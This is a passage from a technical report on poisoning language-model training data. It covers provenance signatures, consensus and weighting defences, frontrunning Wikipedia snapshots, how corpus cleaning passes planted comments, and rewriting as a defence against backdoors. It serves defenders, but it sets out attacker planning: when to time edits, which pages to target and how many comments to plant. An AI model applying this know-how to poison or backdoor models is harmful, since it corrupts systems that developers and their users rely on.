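3. A second program extracts the text, comment included, and signs a new entry that refers to the first.
4. The curator cleans the corpus, signs the release and enters its root in a public log.
5. A developer downloads the release. The hashes match, the signatures are valid, and the root is the one everybody else received. The developer trains a model on the comment.

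The record is accurate, but it lists the crawler as the handler and omits the person who wrote the comment. The chain of signatures begins only when the crawler arrives, so nobody has vouched for the comment itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, likewise concludes that signatures, hashes and lineage records improve transparency but do not establish that a system will behave safely.

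Signatures can also mislead when an attacker steals the credentials needed to make them. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that in June 2026, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious software packages that carried supply-chain integrity signatures.

The record in the example is still of some use if someone later identifies the comment as part of a campaign, because the developer can then find the page and every later version of its text. The other comments in the campaign are harder to find because they are on unrelated sites under unrelated names, and nothing in their records connects them.

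### What governments recommend

The NSA wrote its May 2025 guidance with partners including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The guidance is mainly for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

Besides the hashes and periodic rechecks in the previous section, the agencies want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. The agencies say users should examine a dataset before taking it in, sign it at that point, and keep it in a signed append-only database. Users should verify the database before every training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit all the data. They should also consider demanding formal certificates from anyone who supplies data or models.

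The NSA and its partners want suppliers to certify that a system is free from "known compromised data". Because this wording covers only known problems, a supplier who has never looked for poison can honestly sign the certificate. The agencies also ask curators and model developers to disclose their filtering methods and supply test results showing how well these work. This request is more useful because a buyer can dispute test results.

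The agencies say they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and they call the work "a best-effort endeavor". But elsewhere in the same document they tell organisations to make sure their data contains nothing malicious.

Two other parts of the guidance look weak against later evidence. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that clean data did not dilute the poison, even with only a few hundred poisoned documents. The agencies also advise operators that a slow decline in a model's performance is probably natural drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. An operator who follows this rule could easily mistake a patient attack for drift, and may see no decline from a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

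Newer official advice covers the supply chain more broadly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre revised *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) in March, with backing from agencies in seven other countries. The new edition adds advice on testing whether models perform as expected and on quarantining data, which means holding it apart from internal systems until someone has tested it. Quarantine gives a defender time to study the data before using it, though a backdoor may still pass the tests.

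### Agreement between sites

Open crawls have no original to compare a page against. A large change isn't suspicious in itself, because honest owners rewrite their pages too. Carlini and colleagues call any list of trusted domains ad hoc at best. They suggest using consensus instead, and the NSA and its partners recommend it. Under this rule, a developer accepts a claim, or an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites.

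If the rule requires k independent sites, with k greater than 1, an attacker who has bought one expired domain or hacked one blog gets nothing into the corpus. The rule works best against this kind of attacker, who has complete control over a few sites.

The obvious drawback is the loss of true material that few sites carry. A town's only newspaper may be the sole source for what its council decided, and a new scientific result first appears on one page. Small languages have fewer sites that could agree with one another. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning from researchers who examined LAION-400M that careless filtering is likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences", and a high k would do this systematically.

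The rule also depends on the sites being independent, and one party can own many of them. Carlini and colleagues compare this to the problem blockchains face in stopping one participant from posing as many. A developer could count owners instead of domains, but registration records often hide the owner, and an attacker can plant comments on sites they don't own. Honest sites aren't always independent either, since a hundred of them may reprint the same press release.

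An attacker can therefore pass a consensus check by spreading poison thinly across many sites. Planting the same claim on 250 unrelated sites satisfies any threshold k up to 250, and if the Souly result is a guide, the attacker had to plant about that many documents anyway. A k high enough to exclude this attacker would also exclude nearly all honest text.

Captioned images are fairly easy to compare across sites, but for ordinary prose a program has to decide whether two differently worded pages make the same claim. Corpus builders also delete duplicates, so they would have to count the agreeing sites first. Carlini and colleagues leave such designs to future work, saying that the designs depend on how each developer processes the data.

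The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations without the resources to vet a web crawl avoid such data until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. A hospital that needs a narrow classifier could follow this advice, but anyone pretraining a general language model would have to give up nearly all the available text.

### Less weight for pages that anyone can write on

A developer can also keep doubtful pages but use them less. Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages that accept posts without a login, or giving them less weight in training. They scanned stored Common Crawl pages and found that 84,429 of the 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had comment forms that required no login. They also estimate that 3.4% of all pages have comments. If the two samples are comparable, these figures suggest that the measure would affect about 0.8% of a crawl (this report's calculation).

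The effect on an attacker is simple to work out. If the training program uses each such page with probability w, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents must get

N = 250 / w

of them as far as the final selection. With w = 0.1 the requirement rises to 2,500, the same as for a filter that catches 90% of the poison. The developer gives up about 0.7% of the crawled pages and doesn't have to recognise poison at all. That is cheap compared with consensus, although Graf and colleagues did not test the idea.

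Its main weakness is that attackers can post on other pages. The other 77% of pages with comments require an account, but many sites let anyone create one. A developer also has to know whether a page accepted anonymous comments when each comment was posted, which may differ from its current settings. If a blog accepted anonymous comments for years and then introduced a login, a crawler that visits today will record the login requirement but still collect the old anonymous comments. To catch these, the provenance record would need a history of each page's settings, built by comparing older crawls.

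Weighting by page also penalises the blog's article along with the comments below it. A more direct remedy would be for WordPress to require a login to comment by default, which would close new sites to anonymous comments without any effort from the people who build corpora. Graf and colleagues found that a default WordPress installation allowed anonymous comments. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments in the scan and about four-fifths of those with open comment forms.

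### Third-party datasets in post-training

After pretraining, developers post-train a model on much smaller collections of examples to teach it to hold a conversation, write code or operate a computer. They often get these collections from someone else. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that for agents that write code, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on a victim's machine.

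Planting material in such a dataset is in one respect easier than planting it on the web, because every poisoned example goes in if a developer downloads the dataset and uses all of it. A comment that is already on a blog has only about one chance in 25 of reaching the final corpus (this report's calculation from Graf and colleagues' estimates). The attacker may not need many poisoned examples, since clean examples did little to dilute the poison in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

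Provenance checks are also more useful here than in a crawl, because there is only one publisher to investigate and the files may be few enough for people to read a good part of them. A developer can ask which person or model wrote the examples and what changed between versions. The answers may be poor. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* summarises earlier analyses of public model hubs, which found many items whose provenance nobody could verify. The same questions apply to a downloaded model, because a backdoor planted in its earlier training can survive the developer's own training.

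An honest publisher can still distribute poisoned data. Some datasets for training agents consist of recordings of another AI agent working on live websites. If one of those sites contains hidden instructions, the agent may follow them during the recording, and the publisher will then sign an accurate record of a hijacked session. The provenance record should therefore list every page the agent visited, so that a developer who later learns of a malicious site can find and remove the sessions that included it.

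## Choosing when to take a snapshot

A provenance record shows when a curator collected each item. If an attacker can predict that time, they can edit a page just before the snapshot copies it, which is called frontrunning poisoning. A curator of Wikipedia text can stop most of these attacks by copying articles in a random order, or by giving moderators time to review recent edits before publishing the snapshot. On the open web, the nearest substitute is to compare each page with an older copy.

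### How a short-lived edit becomes permanent

A vandal who edits a Wikipedia article at a random moment is unlikely to get the edit into a snapshot, because somebody will usually repair the article before the snapshot copies it. But if the vandal knows when the snapshot will reach the article, they can make the edit just beforehand, leaving little time for anyone to repair it.

Carlini and colleagues describe the attack in terms of two lengths of time. One is d, the time between the attacker's edit and the moment the snapshot copies the page. The other is the review time Δ, which is how long moderators take to find and undo a malicious edit. The attack succeeds when d is shorter than Δ, so a defence has to ensure that

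d > Δ

A curator usually can't make volunteer moderators work faster, but can time the snapshot so that an attacker would have to keep poisoned text in place for longer than moderators normally allow.

### How exposed Wikipedia was

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and offers regular snapshots instead, so people who train models on Wikipedia mostly use the same files. Wikipedia text made up more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, though its share of modern training sets is far smaller.

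In 2022, snapshots of the English edition started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran at once, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the start times, and the copying speed changed little from one snapshot to the next. Carlini and colleagues could therefore use one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They knew the timing of the earlier snapshot only approximately, which added as much as another 30 minutes of error, so they assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the right moment, on average.

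The researchers used existing edits to estimate how long vandalism lasts on Wikipedia, because they thought it would be unethical to vandalise articles themselves. They took all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by phrases that editors commonly use when they undo something. They then measured the time between each reversion and the edit just before it. If the vandalism was in an older edit, this makes the reversion look faster than it was.

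| Time since the edit | Share of reversions made by then |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | About 65% |
| 1 hour | About 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, so an attacker who edited an hour too early would still succeed fairly often.

To estimate how many articles an attacker could poison, Carlini and colleagues considered two ways to fail. The attacker may edit too late, after the snapshot has copied the article, or too early, so that a volunteer undoes the edit first. For each article they multiplied two terms:

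P(success) = [1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0] × P(nobody undoes it before the copy)

The average over all articles was 6.5%, a deliberately low estimate. The researchers knew only an interval within which the snapshot had copied each article, so they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the interval began and survived until the interval ended. They also allowed the attacker only one attempt per article.

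However, the estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on abusive users. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to make about 3,850 malicious edits in roughly a day (this report's calculation). Carlini and colleagues expect the limits and bans to keep the success rate of real attacks well below 6.5%. An attacker who wants to change what a model learns about one company or person needs far fewer edits, so these measures would do less to stop them.

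The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The share of articles an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were more exposed than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

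### Copying articles in random order

Copying articles in a random order prevents an attacker from knowing when the snapshot will reach a particular one. Suppose that the snapshot takes a period T and is equally likely to reach an article at any moment in that period. If a malicious edit stays up for Δ, the chance that the snapshot copies the article during that time is Δ/T. The share of attacked articles that escape is therefore

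1 − Δ/T

Carlini and colleagues put the average review time on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If a snapshot takes 24 hours and copies articles in random order, it has about a 90% chance (1 − 2.5/24) of missing a malicious edit that is removed after 2.5 hours.

The remaining 10% is not comparable with the 6.5% that the researchers estimated for Wikipedia without any defence. The 6.5% is a low estimate for an attacker with imperfect predictions. With perfect predictions, an attacker could edit seconds before the copy and nearly always succeed. An attacker who edits an hour early succeeds about 32% of the time, and random order would cut this to about 10%.

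To make this change for English Wikipedia, Wikimedia would need to alter only the order of copying, because the snapshot already took nearly a day. Users would still get the file on the same date. A small edition would benefit less. If its snapshot takes an hour and its moderators need 2.5 hours to revert a malicious edit, an edit made at the start will still be there when the copying ends. The curator would have to slow the copying down or start it at an unannounced time.

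A longer period gives better protection. If the curator spread the copying over a week, the formula would give 98.5% (this report's calculation). The articles in the snapshot would then date from different days, and a passage that an editor moved between articles that week might appear twice or not at all. Wikimedia's users have long accepted some inconsistency like this. A developer explained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Produce stub dumps for all wikis* (2015) that there were no true snapshots, because each step of the export read the live database as it ran.

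The formula also assumes that the attacker gives up after one reversion. In general, the chance of capture is the fraction of the period that the malicious text is on the page. If an attacker used other accounts to restore the text four times, and all five edits lasted 2.5 hours each, the text would be up for 12.5 of the 24 hours and have about an even chance of being captured. Wikipedia's administrators can lock the page or ban the accounts before that happens, so a repeated attack is easier on a page that few people watch.

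### Giving moderators time before publication

A curator can also hold a snapshot back while moderators check what is in it. Carlini and colleagues consider this the more comprehensive of their two defences. It works as follows:

1. The curator copies an article and sets the copy aside.
2. Moderators continue their usual work on the live article for a period T, which should be longer than Δ.
3. If a trusted moderator undoes an edit that is in the copy, the curator undoes it in the copy as well.
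4. At the end of the period, the curator publishes the corrected copy.

The curator must accept changes only from trusted moderators. Otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete accurate text or undo a moderator's repair.

Extending the waiting period from five minutes to one day raises the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%, which cuts the vandalism they miss to a fifth.

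Delaying publication gives moderators time to revert malicious edits, but it helps only if the curator also applies those reversions to the data. Wikimedia's daily files of new revisions leave out edits made in the 12 hours before the export runs. If a vandal's edit falls just before that cut-off and the repair just after it, the day's file will contain the edit without the repair.

Anyone who builds a corpus can do this without Wikimedia's help, because Wikimedia also exports every past revision of each article with its date. The builder can choose a moment at least a day before the export and take each article as it stood then, or the repaired version if an established editor undid that one during the following day. The builder can also pick the moment at random and keep it secret, which makes frontrunning even harder. This method is the report's own suggestion, and its main drawback is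 having to process the full history, which is many times larger than the current text.

A one-day wait makes a monthly snapshot only one day older, though the final version leaves out that day's ordinary updates. A company that wants its model to cover this morning's news would notice the difference, but it would need another source for that news anyway.

### What the averages hide

Half of all reversions happen within five minutes, but the average review time is 2.5 hours, mostly because some reversions take much longer. If 10% of reversions take more than a day, they alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average (this report's calculation). The average is therefore a poor guide to how long either the typical reverted edit or the slow ones an attacker would want stay up.

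Neither defence does much about those slow cases. If an edit will stay up for more than a day, an attacker can make it just as a 24-hour copying period begins, and the snapshot will include it whatever the copying order. A one-day wait for moderators will also end before anyone undoes the edit. Because both defences fail on largely the same edits, combining them adds less than it would if their failures were independent. If each lets through 10% of malicious edits, the share that survives both could be close to 10%, rather than the 1% expected with independent failures.

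Attackers can also look for pages where repairs are slow. Carlini and colleagues warn that they might choose less active articles or languages with fewer moderators. The edit history is public, so an attacker can see which pages go months without an edit from an experienced editor. A curator can use the same history to set a longer wait for those pages, or to leave out their most recent edits. The dataset loses little current information this way, since an article that nobody has edited for months rarely contains urgent news.

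Low figures for small languages also need care because they may reflect only a lack of data. In some editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, Carlini and colleagues could place the time of each copy only within a wide interval, so their strict method produced very low estimates of how many articles an attacker could poison. These editions may still have few people to repair damage.

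All these reversion times come from edits that somebody eventually undid, so the 90% does not include edits that reviewers never notice.

### What Wikimedia does in 2026

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the vulnerability and proposed both defences. The researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since changed its schedule and rebuilt much of its export software, but its engineers' public task records show no sign that it adopted random order or a wait for moderators.

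The exports kept their twice-monthly timetable for almost three years after the paper appeared. In early 2026, a developer told The Anome, in *SQL metadata files problem*, that Wikimedia had gone from producing the files on the 1st and 20th to producing them only on the 1st. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records that staff agreed at a meeting on 12 January to publish files from the new software beside the old ones and to drop the mid-month run. Staff recommended the new files as more stable, and security did not come up. An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two, but the date is as easy to predict as before.

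The timing within each export has probably changed. The old software read articles from the live database one after another. The new software reads from tables that Wikimedia updates daily, one of which, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), contains the current text of every page. Whether an export includes a malicious edit therefore depends on when the table takes in the edit, rather than on the order in which the software writes the files. If each update includes all edits up to a fixed hour, the attacker has to predict only one time for the whole encyclopedia, which is easier than predicting a separate time for each article. In that case, randomizing the export order would not help, and Wikimedia would have to vary the cut-off or apply reversions made after it.

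The old software is also still in use. Wikimedia marked its files of all pages and their histories as deprecated, but in early 2026 it had no plan to stop producing the file that contains mainly articles. Anyone assessing a corpus should therefore ask which Wikimedia file it came from.

Some users depend on the fixed dates. In 2015 Wikimedia's staff and volunteers wanted the files early in the month to publish the previous month's statistics. When the mid-month run disappeared without notice in January 2026, a user complained that this had broken their work, and an engineer agreed that Wikimedia should have announced it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025) describes how engineers deliberately scheduled the new exports to follow the old timetable. Random publication dates would inconvenience these users, but a hidden cut-off or a one-day wait would not bother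 most of them. The full history of English Wikipedia already took more than 26 hours to export in a test of the new software.

Wikimedia's new XML export files come with SHA-256 hashes, which engineers added in *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2025). These hashes do not stop frontrunning, because Wikimedia computes them after the export has copied the malicious edit.

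Companies can also get Wikipedia's text from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service. Wikimedia Enterprise explains in *What are the advantages of using the Snapshot API* that it updates its snapshots at the end of each day, Coordinated Universal Time. That cut-off is at least as predictable as the monthly one. But daily copies make a review period simple, because a customer can keep Monday's snapshot until Tuesday's arrives and look for edits that moderators have undone in between.

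### When Common Crawl visits a page

Common Crawl's timetable is also regular. Crawls ran from 6 to 19 November 2025 (Common Crawl, *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025), from 6 to 19 February 2026 (Common Crawl, *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026) and from 7 to 20 August 2026 (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). An outsider can guess roughly which two weeks a crawl will cover, but it is much harder to guess when the crawler will fetch a particular page.

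This already gives about the same protection as random order. If the crawler were equally likely to fetch a page at any time in the two weeks, a comment that a moderator removed after 2.5 hours would have less than a 1% chance of being on the page when it was fetched (this report's calculation). But on many sites, nobody removes planted comments. On those sites Δ has no upper limit. The attacker doesn't need to predict the crawl time, and changing the crawl date would not help, because the comment will be there whenever the crawler arrives.

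### Comparing a page with its older copies

Since nobody reviews the whole web, a corpus builder can use older crawls to find recently added text. For each page, the builder looks up the previous copy from the same address, extracts the text from both copies with the same software, and compares them paragraph by paragraph. If an article from 2019 has a new comment in the 2026 copy, the comparison will flag the comment but not the article.

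The builder can then hold back flagged text until a later crawl finds it again. Text that stays up through both crawls will pass, so an attacker has to keep it in place between them, usually for weeks. This lengthens d in the same way as Wikipedia's waiting period, and it works on sites whose owners remove spam every week or two.

Flagged text is also a better place to search for a campaign than the whole crawl. Similar praise for one product may not stand out among billions of pages. It is more suspicious if it appeared under old articles on hundreds of unrelated sites between two crawls. An honest product launch can produce the same pattern, so a builder would still have to examine the flagged text.

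The builder cannot rely on hashes for this comparison. The Common Crawl mailing-list thread *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries* explains that Common Crawl's index includes a hash of each page's raw code. But when Common Crawl used such hashes to estimate how much content successive crawls share, the overlap was close to the estimate's 1% error. A new advertisement or a different date in the header can change a page's code, and therefore its hash, even if the article is the same. The builder therefore has to compare the extracted text, which takes much more computing.

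Many pages have no older copy to compare against. The August 2026 crawl contained 2.14 billion pages, and Paris and colleagues report that 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. That is about 33%, up from about 30% in February 2026 and 28% in November 2025 (this report's calculations from Common Crawl's figures). An attacker who creates new pages instead of commenting on old ones can avoid the comparison, at least until the next crawl.

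The comparison can also make old text look new. Common Crawl cuts off very long pages, and in March 2025 it raised the limit from 1 to 5 mebibytes (a mebibyte is about a million characters of plain English text). If a builder compares copies of a long page from before and after that change, the later part may seem to have been added recently even if it had been there for years. The builder should treat the age of such text as unknown.

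Holding back all new text makes a corpus far less current than a one-day wait does on Wikipedia. A news report at a new address would have to wait for a second crawl, typically a month or more later, and the corpus would lose it if the publisher took it down before then or the crawler did not return. A builder could avoid most of this loss by delaying only visitors' comments. Few pages have comments, as Graf and colleagues found, and few comments contain news that must reach a model within the month. This rule would still exclude comments that moderators remove between crawls, but it would not delay anything on a site that the attacker owns.

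## What ordinary corpus cleaning removes

After collecting pages, a corpus builder runs software that removes junk, foreign-language text and duplicates. This cleaning discards most pages that contain planted text, but it discards pages without it at nearly the same rate, because it was designed to select readable text rather than detect attacks. Cleaning does force an attacker to post more text, and it removes some kinds of poison that look unnatural. But a fluent opinion in a comment section usually stays in the corpus if the rest of the page does.

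### What each step does

Dolma 3 is a useful example because its builders published their software and the results of each cleaning step. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the models trained on Dolma 3, explains how they reduced 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases to 9.7 billion.

The first step is text extraction, in which a program tries to separate the main text in a page's raw code from menus, headers and other clutter. Dolma 3 uses the extractor Resiliparse, as did the earlier corpus DCLM. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), DCLM's builders chose Resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast as the rival extractor Trafilatura and led to similar model performance.

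Simple rules then remove pages and lines:

| Step | What it removes | Share of all documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address filter | Pages whose address contains a word on a spam or adult blocklist | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves a lot | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Lines full of numbers or stock phrases such as "items in cart", and pages with little else | 2.8% |
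| Language | Pages that a classifier does not recognise as English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Pages with under five sentences, or with many odd ones, such as those full of capitals | 3.7% |

The rules overlap, so the share a step removes depends partly on which steps ran before it. The builders put the cost of this processing at about $11,300, or roughly one dollar per 22 million documents (this report's calculation).

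Deduplication removes repeated text, which reduces memorisation and makes the corpus more varied. Deleting exact copies cut Dolma 3 from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies, which share about 80% of their short word sequences, left 9.8 billion. A final pass for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more removed 14% of the remaining text.

Finally, a classifier gives each page a quality score. The builders trained it to score text higher when it resembles helpful answers, using forum explanations and conversations with AI models as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. They sorted the corpus by topic, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic, and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

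None of these steps checks whether someone planted the text or whether it is true. Builders mostly choose cleaning rules by training small models on the cleaned text and comparing their scores on standard tests. The Dolma 3 team, for example, tried a set of sentence rules from another dataset and kept only the two that improved quality. A backdoor that nobody triggers doesn't lower a test score, so this method gives builders no reason to adopt a rule that would remove one. Graf and colleagues also point out that the filters work on whole documents, so they evaluate a comment together with the article above it.

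Cleaning can even help an attacker. When Dolma 3's software finds near-copies, it keeps the one that Common Crawl fetched most recently. If a stranger adds a 38-word comment to an article of more than about 150 words, the old and new copies still overlap by over 80% (this report's calculation). The software will then delete the clean copy and keep the poisoned one if it compares them. The model may train on the comment up to seven times if the article is in the highest quality tier.

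### How much planted text gets through

Graf and colleagues estimated that a planted comment has a 0.13% probability of inclusion (see the first section). They tested this by replacing the real comments on pages from one Common Crawl release with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The table breaks the estimate down by stage for an attacker who tries 100,000 pages at random (the counts are this report's calculation).

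| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

Together, the last three rates give 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 5.5%, and the whole product is

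0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

Deduplication made no difference. That is unsurprising, since the researchers removed only duplicate documents and each planted comment was on a different page.

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of pages when the researchers left the original comments in place. If this cleaning were used as a poison detector, those figures would be its recall and false-positive rate, and it would do barely better than discarding pages at random.

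A further experiment suggests that whether a comment survives filtering depends much more on its page than on its wording. The researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments containing false claims, then revise them over several rounds using feedback on which ones had survived. Survival did not significantly improve. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page scored nearly 300 times the quality threshold for the page's topic. Polishing a comment is therefore unlikely to help an attacker get it past the filters, but what the comment says also has little effect on whether it is removed.

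Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 documents, this report's planning figure, into the corpus. They consider this feasible with automated commenting.

They also compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. The comparison is loose because the Wikipedia figure is a share of the cleaned corpus, while the 0.13% is a share of pages before cleaning and assumes that the attacker posts on every page with comments. In a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, the size of the one from August 2026, 0.13% would be about 2.8 million poisoned pages (this report's calculation). Dolma 3 contains 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so the number of pages open to attack is of the same order of magnitude.

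### How far to trust the estimate

The 0.13% figure is an average over pages chosen blindly, but a real attacker can choose which pages to target. On pages with comments, the chance of reaching the corpus is about 4%. Many of the remaining losses occur at the English filters, which an attacker can largely avoid by posting only on English pages. If the other rates stayed the same, about 10% of those comments would reach the corpus, so an attacker would need about 2,600 comments to place 250 documents, instead of 190,000 blind attempts (this report's calculation).

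Other parts of the estimate favour the attacker. The researchers posted comments only on a local copy of WordPress with its default settings, where the text appeared in the scraped page. Live sites may block automated posts, hold comments for approval or delete them before a crawler arrives. AI companies' own crawlers may also visit different pages from Common Crawl's.

The filtering rates come from a single pipeline, and others keep very different pages. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors on the same crawl data and applied the same filters to the results. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one of the extractors. They recommend combining the output of all three, which yielded up to 71% more text without lowering test scores. A builder who did this would also give a planted comment three chances to get into the training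 data.

Some builders have dropped the rule-based filters for pages that a quality classifier has already selected. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that the team behind Nemotron-CC, another large corpus, got more data this way with no loss in model performance. In the Graf experiment, the rules removed 71.2% of the pages that reached them. Without them, and with the other rates unchanged, the inclusion probability would be about 0.47% (this report's calculation). The true figure would probably be lower, because the quality filter would reject some of the junk that the rules catch.

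### Why advertisements fail

Text planted in advertisements doesn't reach Common Crawl, which stores pages without running the scripts that load ads. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders. Another 0.15% contained image banners, most of the rest could not be classified, and none contained a text advertisement.

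A crawler that runs scripts would fill most of these slots, so the researchers also used one to revisit 10,000 pages. About three-quarters of the slots then held an advertisement in a separate frame. Browsers isolate such frames from the surrounding page, so the advertisement's text did not become part of the page's text. In 5.6% of slots, text appeared in the page itself, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code, none of it written by advertisers.

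This protection is an unintended side effect of how advertising networks isolate one another's content. It does not cover sponsored articles, because the publisher puts them on the page like any other text. The researchers left such articles out because the publisher has to approve them, which makes them hard to place on thousands of sites.

### Rewriting pages with a language model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This is meant to improve the data, but it also changes the exact strings that many backdoors depend on. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison, each in at least 250 pages that had passed every filter. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

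| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Share of documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | Both the trigger and the garbled text | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The word-for-word repeat | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

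Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against the gibberish backdoor behind the 250-document figure. An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 16 million of them for 250 documents to survive both the filters and the rewriting (this report's calculation). For belief manipulation, the attacker would need only about 1.5 times as many attempts as without rewriting, because a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve what a passage claims. Harmful answers also survive rewriting, but mostly without the trigger meant to elicit them.

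This protection covers only the pages that the model rewrites. Dolma 3's main pretraining mix consists of natural text, and *Olmo 3* describes rewriting mainly for smaller math and code collections used later in training. *ReScraper* (2026), a system that cleans web pages with a model, rewrites 30% of them, deletes 25%, and keeps the other 46% unchanged or with only some of the text removed.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested rewriting as a defence for fine-tuning data. They used four models with up to 8 billion parameters and five known backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. Without a defence, the attacks worked on 74.6% of prompts on average. Plain paraphrasing reduced this to 41.0%. It fell to 30.7% when the researchers gave the rewriting model a few harmless examples similar to each training item, so that it had safe wording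 to imitate.

In their timing test, this method lengthened the whole process from 4.7 minutes to 6.5. That is a small delay for fine-tuning, but a pretraining corpus has trillions of tokens to rewrite. The remaining 30.7% is also too high for a developer to rely on rewriting alone. Some poison doesn't depend on wording that a person would notice. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a preference through fine-tuning data, even though they had filtered out references to the subject of that preference. The preference persisted after another model had paraphrased every answer.

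### Handling comments separately

Graf and colleagues propose that extractors treat visitors' comments differently from the rest of the page. A builder could remove comments before extracting the text, or keep them and apply separate filters for quality or age. Removing the comments would stop the attack in this experiment wherever the software recognised the comment section. It would also keep the article, unlike dropping the whole page.

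Widely used extractors have a setting that controls whether comments are kept. Trafilatura includes comments by default, but its documentation, *Core functions*, lists an option that turns them off. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* describes a setting that determines whether comment sections count as main content. Anyone checking whether a corpus contains comments therefore needs to know both which extractor was used and its settings.

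Removing comments from a news site discards little useful text, because the article is usually the valuable part. On a forum or a question-and-answer site, visitors write nearly everything worth reading, so removing their comments discards more. Comments are also harder to recognise there, because the page may not separate them from the main text. A builder could remove comments from articles and blogs but keep forum posts under stricter checks. An attacker could then post on forums instead, but would have fewer kinds of page to choose from.

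Keeping comments in a separate file would also let a builder look for patterns that page-level cleaning misses. A planted comment of 37.5 words is roughly 225 bytes (this report's calculation), far below the 500-byte minimum for Dolma 3's repeated-passage check. Someone could therefore paste the same comment under thousands of articles without triggering that check. Deduplicating the comments would expose the copies, although an attacker with a language model can easily vary the wording.

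The builder has to separate comments from the article before other cleaning removes the markers that identify them. The instructions in *UltraX* (2026), another system that cleans pages with a model, tell the model to delete comment section headers but do not mention the comments below them. They also tell it to keep text when in doubt, because "over-deletion is worse than under-deletion". If the model deletes the header and leaves the comments, a later filter will treat the comments as the end of the article.

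## Filters built to find poison

Ordinary cleaning selects readable text, so it removes planted comments at nearly the same rate as genuine ones. Filters built specifically to find poison often catch every poisoned example in tests against known attacks, but they do much worse when the attacker knows how the filter works or the poison reads like normal data. In a web-sized corpus, even an accurate filter would discard thousands of clean documents for each poisoned one.

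### What each kind of filter assumes

A filter has to rely on some measurable difference between poisoned and clean examples, because it can't detect a contributor's intent. Each kind of filter is based on a different assumption about what that difference is.

| Kind of filter | What it measures | What it assumes about poison |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier and perplexity tests | How unusual an example is | Poison looks stranger than clean data |
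| Word-frequency comparison | Words that are far more common than in a trusted dataset | The attack repeats telltale words |
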